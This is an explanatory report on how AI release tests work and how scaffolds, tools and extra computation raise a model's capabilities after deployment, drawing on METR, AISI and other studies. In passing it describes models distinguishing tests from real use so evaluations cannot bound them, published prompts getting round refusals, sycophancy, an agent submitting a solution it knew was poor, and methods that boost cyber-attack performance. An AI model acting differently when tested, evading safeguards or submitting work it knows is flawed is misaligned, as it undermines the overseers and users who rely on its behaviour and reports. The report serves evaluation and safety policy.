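# Testing AI Models at Release and How Their Capabilities Change After Deployment

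## What does a release test show, and what can change afterwards?

Companies that build large AI models test them before releasing them. Some tests measure capabilities, such as whether a model can find security flaws in software or help a novice with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Others test the safeguards that should stop the model from doing such things on request. A release test is an evaluation of either kind done at a single point in time, before or at release. Testing before deployment is the dominant way of evaluating AI, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), even though what people use afterwards is rarely one model running alone.

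*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of leading AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, allows a few days to a couple of weeks for testing whether a model has the specific skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm. The product may then stay in use for much longer, and almost everything about it can change during that time.

### A model and the system around it

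A model is a trained neural network. Its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, determine how it turns an input into an output. A long first training run, called pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a purpose with further training on a smaller dataset. Strictly speaking, changing the weights produces a different model.

Most people use an AI model as part of an AI system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and surrounding software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

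Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new coding model could help someone break into software. The tester pastes part of a large program into a plain chat window and asks for a flaw that would let an outsider read other customers' records. The model flags a line that turns out to be harmless. The tester rewords the question a few times, gets no better answer, and records that the model failed.

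An engineer can change what surrounds the model without changing its weights. Tools let the model open every file in the program and run the code. A scaffold is software that lets the model work in steps instead of answering once. The model can make a guess, try an attack on a test copy, read the error message, note what went wrong and try again. The engineer can also allow more inference compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. The model might then reason for longer before each step, or make fifty separate attempts, with a check on which of them works. The same model may well find the flaw it missed before, and the measured gains from such changes are sometimes very large.

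Developers add safeguards by training models to refuse certain requests and by filtering out dangerous inputs and outputs. So the coding model might have failed because it could not find the flaw or because it declined to look properly, and a careless test would score both as zero. Testers who want to measure capability therefore ask for a version with most of the refusals removed.

### What a result is conditional on

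The tester's result is roughly that the model did not find this flaw on a certain day in March, when tested with these weights, a few rewordings of one prompt, no tools, enough computation for a single answer, and the usual refusals in place. This is a much narrower claim than saying the model can't hack.

Outsiders are most likely to overlook how few rewordings a release test tries. Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, and the amount of effort varies widely. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, lists methods that include better prompts, adjusted settings, fine-tuning, scaffolding and breaking through the safeguards. The institute admits that it is still far from getting the performance a well-motivated outsider could. Elicitation can also make a model look more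 capable than it is, if the tester tunes the set-up on the same tasks used to score it.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that every result belongs to an object, a population of cases, a set of conditions, an outcome and a period. Anyone who wants to apply the result to a new situation has to match all five or supply evidence about whatever differs. For the coding model, the object is one build of the model, and failing on one program shows little about a population that includes programs in other languages or of other sizes. Reynolds adds that a result does not carry over to a later period just because the product name is unchanged.

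One product name can cover more than one version of a model. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put a new version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex kept running the July version under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a developer's published account of its tests) for the August release, distinguishes the two by month. The reasoning setting, which controls how much computation the model uses, also matters. According to the card, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest setting, because most use happens there, and its capability evaluations at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but paying subscribers got a slider for choosing the setting themselves, and those who raise it are using the model under conditions different from those in which OpenAI measured safety. OpenAI also ran the tests of disallowed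 content without the system-level safeguards, so those scores describe the model alone rather than ChatGPT as the public uses it.

Computer security has long had this problem. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, a laboratory checks a firewall or router against a written list of requirements. Patel (2026), drawing on experience in such a laboratory, explains in *SoK* that the certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration and does not apply to the next version. A product can even be certified without anyone examining its most-used features, and buyers rarely check whether anyone did. The AI Security Institute describes an independent evaluation of an AI model as a "snapshot" and considers the science too young for certification.

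### Why a pass is not a ceiling

The vocabulary gets confusing at this point, because a model passes a test for dangerous capabilities by failing the tasks in it.

A success in a release test is stronger evidence of a capability than a failure is of its absence. If the coding model finds the flaw, the tester knows that it can, unless the answer was in its training data. If it does not, the tester has learned only that this attempt fell short. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation can establish a minimum level of capability, but that there is no principled method for telling whether the tester has drawn out the system's best performance.

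A little notation makes the argument exact. Let *s(e)* be the model's score under a set-up *e*, meaning a particular combination of prompts, tools, scaffold and computation. Let *T* be the set-ups the tester tried and *A* all those available to the people who will use the model. If everything in *T* is also in *A*, then

$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in A} s(e).$$

The left side is the test result. The right side is what matters for safety, and the test doesn't show how much higher it is. *A* also grows with every new tool or published technique, while *T* has been fixed since the day of the test.

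The best test score is an upper bound on what users can get from a model if the tester's set-ups match or beat everything those users could manage. Testers hope to achieve roughly this when they get access to versions without refusals, or permission to fine-tune, that the public will not have. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation by the upper bound it gives, though only for particular models in a particular deployment setting. Barnett and Thiergart accept that the approach could work in principle against human misuse, but doubt that current tests manage it. They also point out that the tester's advantage disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Any upper bound therefore depends on the deployment setting, which tends to change after release.

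Testing has a separate weakness when models can tell a test from real use. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) finds that even the best behavioural evaluation cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities unless the model cooperates.

Regulators and the public read a pass as an upper limit on what a model can do, mostly because the decision they face requires one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the usual procedure: work out how an AI system could cause harm, choose abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, design stand-in tasks for those abilities, try to get the model to do the tasks, and stop if it succeeds. The procedure has no separate step for checking whether the attempt was good enough. If the model fails, development or release goes ahead on the assumption that it lacks the ability, even though the tests show only that nobody observed it. The Frontier Model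 Forum makes the same inference when it treats a missing skill as grounds for judging the risk sufficiently low. OpenAI describes its maximum-effort runs as a way to get an upper bound, but it would be safer to call the result the highest score obtained.

The people who run the tests are often more careful than this. The Frontier Model Forum recommends allowing for better techniques or treating a result as valid for a limited time, because a model that fails a test with current tools may pass it with later ones. That caveat is easily lost when the result is reported as "below the threshold".

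Even so, released models are not reliably more capable than their scores suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which impressive test results often overstate how useful a system is on messy real work. The same score can overstate a model's usefulness to an office manager while understating the capabilities that concern a security official.

### Where the changes come from

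The developer is the obvious source of changes after release. Companies keep fine-tuning their models, connect them to databases of recent facts and add features. If the maker of the coding model lets its chat window run code, users no longer have the plain chat window that the tester used. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and by 29 September it was adding an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI documented that change, but others reach users without any announcement.

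Customers and downstream companies make their own changes by writing new instructions, attaching their own tools and documents, or fine-tuning the model where the developer allows it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model without permission, and the developer cannot recall it after release. Reynolds gives the example of an imagined group of employment lawyers in Ontario who want a research assistant. They would use a model together with a legal database, a drafting template, a citation checker and a lawyer's review. A high score for the model on legal questions doesn't show whether the database search will miss a controlling case. Neither the developer nor the lawyers would see both this workflow and the model's training.

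Sometimes the product stays the same and people get better at using it. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers and users have brought out hidden capabilities long after a model's release. The AI Security Institute distinguishes would-be attackers by their technical ability, subject knowledge and available computing power, but a technique that begins with an expert can spread to less skilled users. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold for finding security flaws, an amateur can use it with the same coding model the next day. The model's version number does not change, and the developer may not know about the scaffold. Users can also pair a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, and get past an obstacle that stopped each model alone.

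The last source of change is the world around the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists several things that can change around language models in clinical and research software, including the company documents a model searches. Risk can change even when the model's performance does not. If the coding model could always exploit a weakness in one obscure piece of software, and a large bank then adopts that software, the capability result is still true, but the conclusion that the ability was harmless no longer holds. The risk can also fall if the software's maker fixes the weakness.

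### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Which test to repeat depends on whether a change affects the model's capability, its behaviour or its safeguards. Capability is what a model can do when someone draws out its best performance, behaviour is what it tends to do in ordinary use, and safeguards limit what the system will do for a given user. These distinctions are not sharp, and Redwood Research concedes that it cannot precisely separate skills from propensities, but they help in choosing a test. A new scaffold makes the coding model better at finding flaws, so its capability test is out of date. An update that makes it more inclined to please users might add no skill but still lead it to approve bad code, so its behaviour tests should be repeated. If somebody publishes a prompt that gets round its refusals, the results of its safeguard test no longer hold.

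The conclusion drawn from one result can also depend on another. A developer that measured weak hacking ability may have reasonably released the coding model with light safeguards. When a scaffold later raises that ability, the safeguard test is still accurate, since the safeguards block the same things as before, but the decision that light safeguards were enough no longer holds.

Behaviour tests can also easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 trials would find no cases about 99 times in 100, yet ten million conversations would contain about a hundred. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a general limit of this kind: below a certain true rate, a clean result from a test of any affordable size is not informative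 evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The same limit applies to re-testing after an update. If the update made the harmful behaviour ten times as common, the same 1,000 trials would still find no cases about nine times in ten.

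## How much can better scaffolding and tools add to a released model?

It is hard to say in general how much a new tool or scaffold adds to a model, because ten extra points on a mathematics test can represent a very different amount of progress from ten extra points on a general-knowledge quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after pretraining. To compare them, they proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much extra training computation would produce the same improvement.

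### Compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has four steps, all on one chosen test:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model that a developer has trained, as efficiently as possible, with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the enhancement to a model with the same training computation *C*, and measure its performance *p*\*.
3. Estimate the training computation *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*\*.
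4. Divide *C*′ by *C*:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for the score on this test as five times the training computation.

Toolformer, one of the survey's examples, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights). Its makers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. On tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and no tools. Pretraining Toolformer's underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 21 times as many. A model without tools would presumably have needed even more computation than GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 20. Fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation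 as pretraining.

GPT-3 differs from the model inside Toolformer in training as well as size, so the training differences may explain part of the result. The gain also varies a lot between tests. Toolformer's gain was above 7 on question answering, but its translation did not improve significantly, even with a translation tool.

Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the original training computation. The computation needed to run the model ranged from unchanged to about a hundred times higher. For example, a scaffold called LATS lets a model explore several courses of action and reflect on its failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, using about 80 times the usual computation to run.

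These figures are now out of date, and they were rough at the time. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers by researchers who may have picked tests that made their technique look good. One formula gave a gain of 1,200,000 for a combination of fine-tuning and voting on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues treated such estimates as a sign that the formula had failed. When they re-estimated the gain from step-by-step prompting with more recent models, it was smaller.

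The unit works worst for scaffolds. A model without scaffolding can't run code or browse the web no matter how long its developer trains it, so many agent tasks have no *C*′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues left several scaffolds without a figure for this reason. They also suspected that the gains from combined enhancements don't simply multiply, although new techniques often built on older ones. Experiments on scaffolds mostly compare success rates instead.

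### Measurements from 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how much OpenAI had improved GPT-4 after pretraining and, separately, how much outsiders could improve it. METR put together 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, building a small web service or answering questions with the help of a browser. Its simplest agent could only run commands and short programs. That agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks with the raw pretrained GPT-4 and on 30% with the version OpenAI released in June 2023.

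METR then gave the agent tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. The success rate rose to 38%. Both figures had a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the increase was not statistically significant.

METR's tentative conclusion was that outsiders can't easily make a dramatic difference to a model that its developer has already trained competently to act as an agent. There were reasons for doubt in both directions. The researchers had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so OpenAI's contribution may look too large. They also lacked full access to the weights, and they thought that dangerous tasks might leave more room for improvement, because OpenAI had probably optimised its model for other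 things. Scaffolds could make matters worse, too. Two open-source scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model inside. (ReAct is a basic loop in which the model reasons, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats.)

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports a much larger gap. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering problems, the institute compared the strongest model of each period in a minimal ReAct loop with the strongest agent, which used the best scaffold anyone outside the institute had built by then. In late 2024 the better scaffold increased the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later began to narrow, and the institute can't tell why. Newer models may depend less on scaffolds, the benchmark may be running out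 of hard tasks, or scaffold builders may need time to catch up with each new model.

### Experiments with newer models

By 2026 the companies that make the models were also selling elaborate scaffolds for them, and some readers of METR's results suspected that its plainer scaffolds were limiting the models' performance. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In February 2026 METR measured the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. It also measured GPT-5's time horizon in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and rates them before choosing one.

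Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. To test the role of chance, METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and the preliminary result barely changed.

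The products may be poorly suited to this kind of test. Their makers designed them for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run without anyone watching. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although no user was there to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

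In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) also found small differences between scaffolds. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in a scaffold called Goose and 46% in each of the other two.

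With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gap of 15 points, which would matter a great deal to someone testing for dangerous capabilities. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds almost the same system prompt and the same playbook of working methods. That made the comparison cleaner but probably removed some of the advantage a well-written scaffold normally has. The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

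*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of long AI research tasks, also found little difference between scaffolds. For each of three models, the best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 across scaffolds. The average over the three attempts varied a little more, by up to 0.055, so the scaffold mainly affected how reliably a model reached its usual level.

Scaffolds had a much bigger effect on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on 139 of these questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. One scaffold was ReAct, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 got 56% right in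 ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The scaffold accounted for all or nearly all of that 28-point gap, while GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points across the scaffolds.

The 28-point gap depends on how spoiled attempts are scored. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models spoiled many attempts, and Starace gets 28 points by excluding them. If they count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Neither method is clearly right. Counting them penalizes the scaffold for a software bug, but the bug occurred when a model fetched web pages, so excluding them may also remove some of the harder work. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level are incomplete.

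The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser and no text editor, while the others had a search tool and an editor, so the 28 points reflect both the loop and the tools. A release tester mostly needs to know this combined effect, though a scaffold designer would want to separate the two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a cleaner comparison, because all its runs finished and two of its scaffolds had identical tools. It got 86% of the harder questions right when it planned first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater, although the confidence intervals overlap. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning throughout, partly to save money, so the gaps could differ in ordinary use.

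Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, on long tasks, the scaffold (often called a harness) can matter more than the choice between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software repairs, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models tested in that standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. The largest gaps they report come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold designed for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. They also cite independent monitoring that found gaps of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

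### Why the results disagree

Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points but gave no measurable improvement on METR's tasks. Both comparisons used the same model and product, at least by name, so the results most likely differ because of the tasks or the scaffolds Claude Code was compared with.

The gap between two scaffolds depends on the worse one as much as on the better one. METR compared Claude Code with scaffolds it had been using for its own tests for some time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared a specialist scaffold with a generalist one on the kind of task the specialist was built for, and much of the 34-point gap probably reflects how poorly the generalist suited that task. The AI Security Institute compared a minimal loop with the best scaffold available anywhere, which favours a large gap because the best is chosen from many developers' work. An attacker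 can likewise try every published scaffold and keep whichever works on their target, so the institute's comparison is closer to the security problem than a comparison of two sensible defaults.

How much a scaffold adds also depends on the kind of task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight Qwen and DeepSeek models on three kinds of software task. They ran each model in mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and in OpenCode, a full product. On SWE-bench Pro, where a repair usually touches a few files, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points for Qwen3-Max to 2.67 for the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, those in the middle gained more, and the strongest scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't handle a complicated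 scaffold, while a strong one no longer needs it for this sort of work.

On ProgramBench, where a model must build an entire program from scratch, the newest models benefited most. Claude Code raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 9.45 points over mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.62. Starace found a similar split on GAIA. From Anthropic's smallest model to its largest, the gap between scaffolds on easy questions fell from 25 points to 13 and then 3. On hard questions it was 26, 22 and 28, again leaving out the spoiled attempts. Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but this prediction failed on the hard questions.

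Developers' training probably explains a good part of the shrinkage in scaffolding gains on familiar tasks. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks have had years of attention, and Hu and colleagues think developers may have trained their models specifically for such tasks. A model that has already learned to look for the fault, make a small change and run the tests gains little from a scaffold that prompts it to do so. METR's 2024 experiment fits this account, since OpenAI's training had produced most of the improvement before METR added its scaffolds.

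Training can't always replace the scaffold, however. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which "student" models were trained to work without the scaffolds their "teachers" used. Students the same size as their teachers never quite matched them. Students came closer when they were larger, could reason for longer, or had a simpler scaffold to replace. The shortfall has a mathematical explanation. Under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, a model that reasons only briefly cannot carry out certain searches that a scaffold can run step by step.

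For these reasons, the convergence on SWE-bench may not extend to dangerous capabilities. Developers train models heavily for ordinary software repair but have good reason not to train them to carry out a long attack on a hospital network, so an outsider's scaffold might improve performance more on that kind of task. This is an inference from how the gains arise, and none of these experiments tested it.

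Finding the right scaffold also takes some searching. Hu and colleagues added one component at a time to mini-SWE-agent and tested it with two models on ProgramBench. Better file tools raised the models' scores by 4.57 and 3.54 points, and helpers with task-specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised them by 5.91 and 4.46. Helpers with generic job descriptions lowered the scores. Compressing the record of earlier work lowered them by 4.86 and 3.85 points, apparently because it removed requirements that the model still needed.

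One task was to recreate jq, a program for processing data. With the minimal scaffold, the model ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved, learned too little, and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another program, the minimal agent checked the original's behavior only three times before it started writing, and the fuller scaffold made it check 45 times. Whether the number of checks fell or rose, the improvement came from better-directed exploration.

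*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, found that the number of features in a scaffold does not predict how well it works. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work and found that neither product was consistently better, because the results depended on the model and the scientific field. A tester therefore can't assume that the scaffold with the best reputation will get the best results from a given model.

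### Do newer models make re-testing old ones unnecessary?

A developer could accept all of this and still see no reason to retest an old model. The developer might expect a stronger model to appear within months and go through its own release test. Improvements to the old model would then hardly matter, because anyone who wants dangerous help would use the stronger one.

The AI Security Institute's results on SWE-bench count against part of this argument. Up to late 2025, even the newest and strongest models in a minimal scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation. The table shows how this can happen, using public leaderboard results that Hu and colleagues compiled. It gives the percentage of tasks that two successive Anthropic models solved on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark.

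| Model | mini-SWE-agent (minimal) | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9 | 69.0 | 70.4 |

The older model running in OpenHands scored 1.5 points higher than the newer model running in its minimal scaffold. A tester who ran only the newer model in the minimal scaffold would have measured less capability than was already available to the public.

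The newer model was still ahead whenever both used the same scaffold. The institute compared a new model before anyone had built much around it with an old one after many people had. Its finding shows that an old agent can stay ahead for a while, and that a new model's release test in a simple scaffold is a poor substitute for re-testing the old one. It does not show that old models keep their lead, and the gap was narrowing in the institute's latest data. OpenHands also added 13.6 points to the older Claude model but only 5.5 to the newer one.

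A better reason to re-test old models is that people choose a model partly by whether it will do what they ask. In the same report, the AI Security Institute found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to get round the safeguards of two models released six months apart. If a new scaffold makes an older, lightly guarded model dangerous too, an attacker has good reason to choose that model over a heavily guarded successor, even if the successor scores much higher.

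Newer models can also help improve older ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models built scaffolds for other models. GPT-5.4-mini improved when it built a scaffold for itself, but needed scaffolds from stronger models to reach the highest scores. The release of a stronger model may therefore be a reason to retest its predecessor, although the developer cites it as a reason not to.

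The argument does hold when the new model is just as easy to get, costs no more to use and has safeguards no stronger than the old one's. A better scaffold for the old model then gives an attacker little they didn't already have. A developer would have to check all three conditions, not just whether the new model is more capable.

### Do scaffolds change safety scores?

Developers often measure a model's safety by sending it single questions. Gringras (*Safety Under Scaffolding*, 2026) tested whether the results hold when the same model works inside a scaffold. The study covers six models and 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks, which test for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sensible decisions about what to refuse. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a pair of agents with one criticising the other's answer,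 and "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts, has the model handle each part separately and combines the results.

On average, ReAct and the critic hardly changed the share of safe answers, which was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, to 68.6%.

Most of that drop may come from a change in question format rather than a change in the model's safety. Three of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it passed the parts of a question to the model. The model then answered an open-ended question, and a later step had to convert its reply into one of the options. Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended versions moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two versions need different scoring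 methods.

The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, the average change under map-reduce was 0.4 points, but map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's open-weight Llama 4 by 18.8.

The reassuring result for ReAct has its own weakness, because the model used no tools in about three-quarters of the runs. The loop called the model again only if it used a tool, so in those runs it was doing much the same thing as in a direct answer. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question. Because these experiments tested the model's answers and not its actions, they reveal little about the safety of an agent that can send emails or delete files.

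*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) used tasks closer to ordinary work. It tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules in 156 cases, using five scaffolds. The averages for the scaffolds were again close together, from 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four models, at 93.6%, when the scaffold included a reviewer, and last, at 82.1%, when the model had to search for the bank's policy. The averages would not have shown a bank this drop. For another of the models, the scaffold made no detectable difference. The evidence that the effect varies between models falls just short of statistical significance.

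## How much does more computation at the time of use add?

A user can often get better results from the same model and scaffold by using more inference compute. In a single attempt, the model can reason more before each step or take more steps. It can also make many separate attempts, with the user keeping the best one, or many copies of it can work at once on different parts of the task.

Testers usually measure this computation in tokens, counting what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads the record of its work at every step, so a long run can use tens of millions of tokens. When the record eventually becomes too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaces the older parts with a summary.

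### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt. As with the rare harmful behaviour described earlier, the chance of seeing no success in *k* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If the coding model from the earlier example finds the flaw in 2% of attempts, ten attempts give about an 18% chance of finding it, and a hundred give about 87%. A tester who stopped after five attempts would see only failures about 90% of the time.

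The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* is the chance of solving one particular task. For most real collections of tasks, using the average success rate as *p* gives too high an answer, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model's average success rate is 2% across a hundred tasks. If it has a 2% chance on each, a hundred attempts at every task will solve about 87 of them. If it always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98, a hundred attempts will still solve only two. Most real collections fall somewhere between these cases.

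*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, six models averaged 41.7% with one long run. With ten shorter runs, they averaged 60.6% when a question counted as solved if any run answered it correctly. If each shorter run had succeeded half as often as the long run, with the same chance on every question, ten independent runs would have reached about 90%. The much smaller gain suggests that the models kept failing on the same questions.

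Repeated attempts also help much less if nobody can tell which answer is correct. The 60.6% depends on an answer key that an ordinary user doesn't have. Many computer security tasks are easy to check, because an attack on a test copy of a program either works or doesn't. A business strategy or a plan for a laboratory experiment has no such quick check. A weak check also lets through more wrong answers as the number of attempts grows. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, a hundred attempts by a model with a 2% success rate will produce about two correct answers and five wrong ones that pass.

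McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a reliable check helps by letting models submit several answers within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

A failed attempt against a live system may also set off an alarm or get the attacker locked out, though practicing on a private copy carries no such risk.

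### Measurements of capability against budget

In early 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger token budgets than security tests normally allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size took about twice as many tokens as the one before. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

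AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most to a security official.

More computation helped models on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long series of connected steps without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested some early models on it with 10 million tokens but later allowed 100 million. No model completed the range with a budget below 30 million. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with the higher limit, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The model's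 average progress was still rising at 100 million tokens.

These ranges are easier than well-defended networks, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

The number of attempts matters too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the same range once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so it was partly luck that the evaluators saw Kimi K3 complete the range at all.

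AISI also estimates time horizons, but for an 80% success rate instead of the 50% that METR uses. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the collection was 12 hours according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published two months earlier. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate goes beyond what it could test directly. AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track progress because it makes models comparable over time, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

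### Where extra tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much six models gained from budgets larger than published tests typically use. The table gives the average gains, measured from the largest published budget where budgets vary.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
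| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

Computation matters on the two software benchmarks too, but most of the improvement came before the starting point in the table. Published tests of these skills already allow large budgets, and AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Beyond the table's starting point, more tokens added little, and in METR's preliminary check with Claude Code, a fourfold token allowance also barely changed the result.

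HealthBench is a better example of a real plateau, since all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. But none of the runs without feedback used its full 10 million tokens, because the software stopped each of them after three equivalent answers in a row. The models had run out of new answers under this set-up, but a scaffold that pushed them to try different approaches might have got further.

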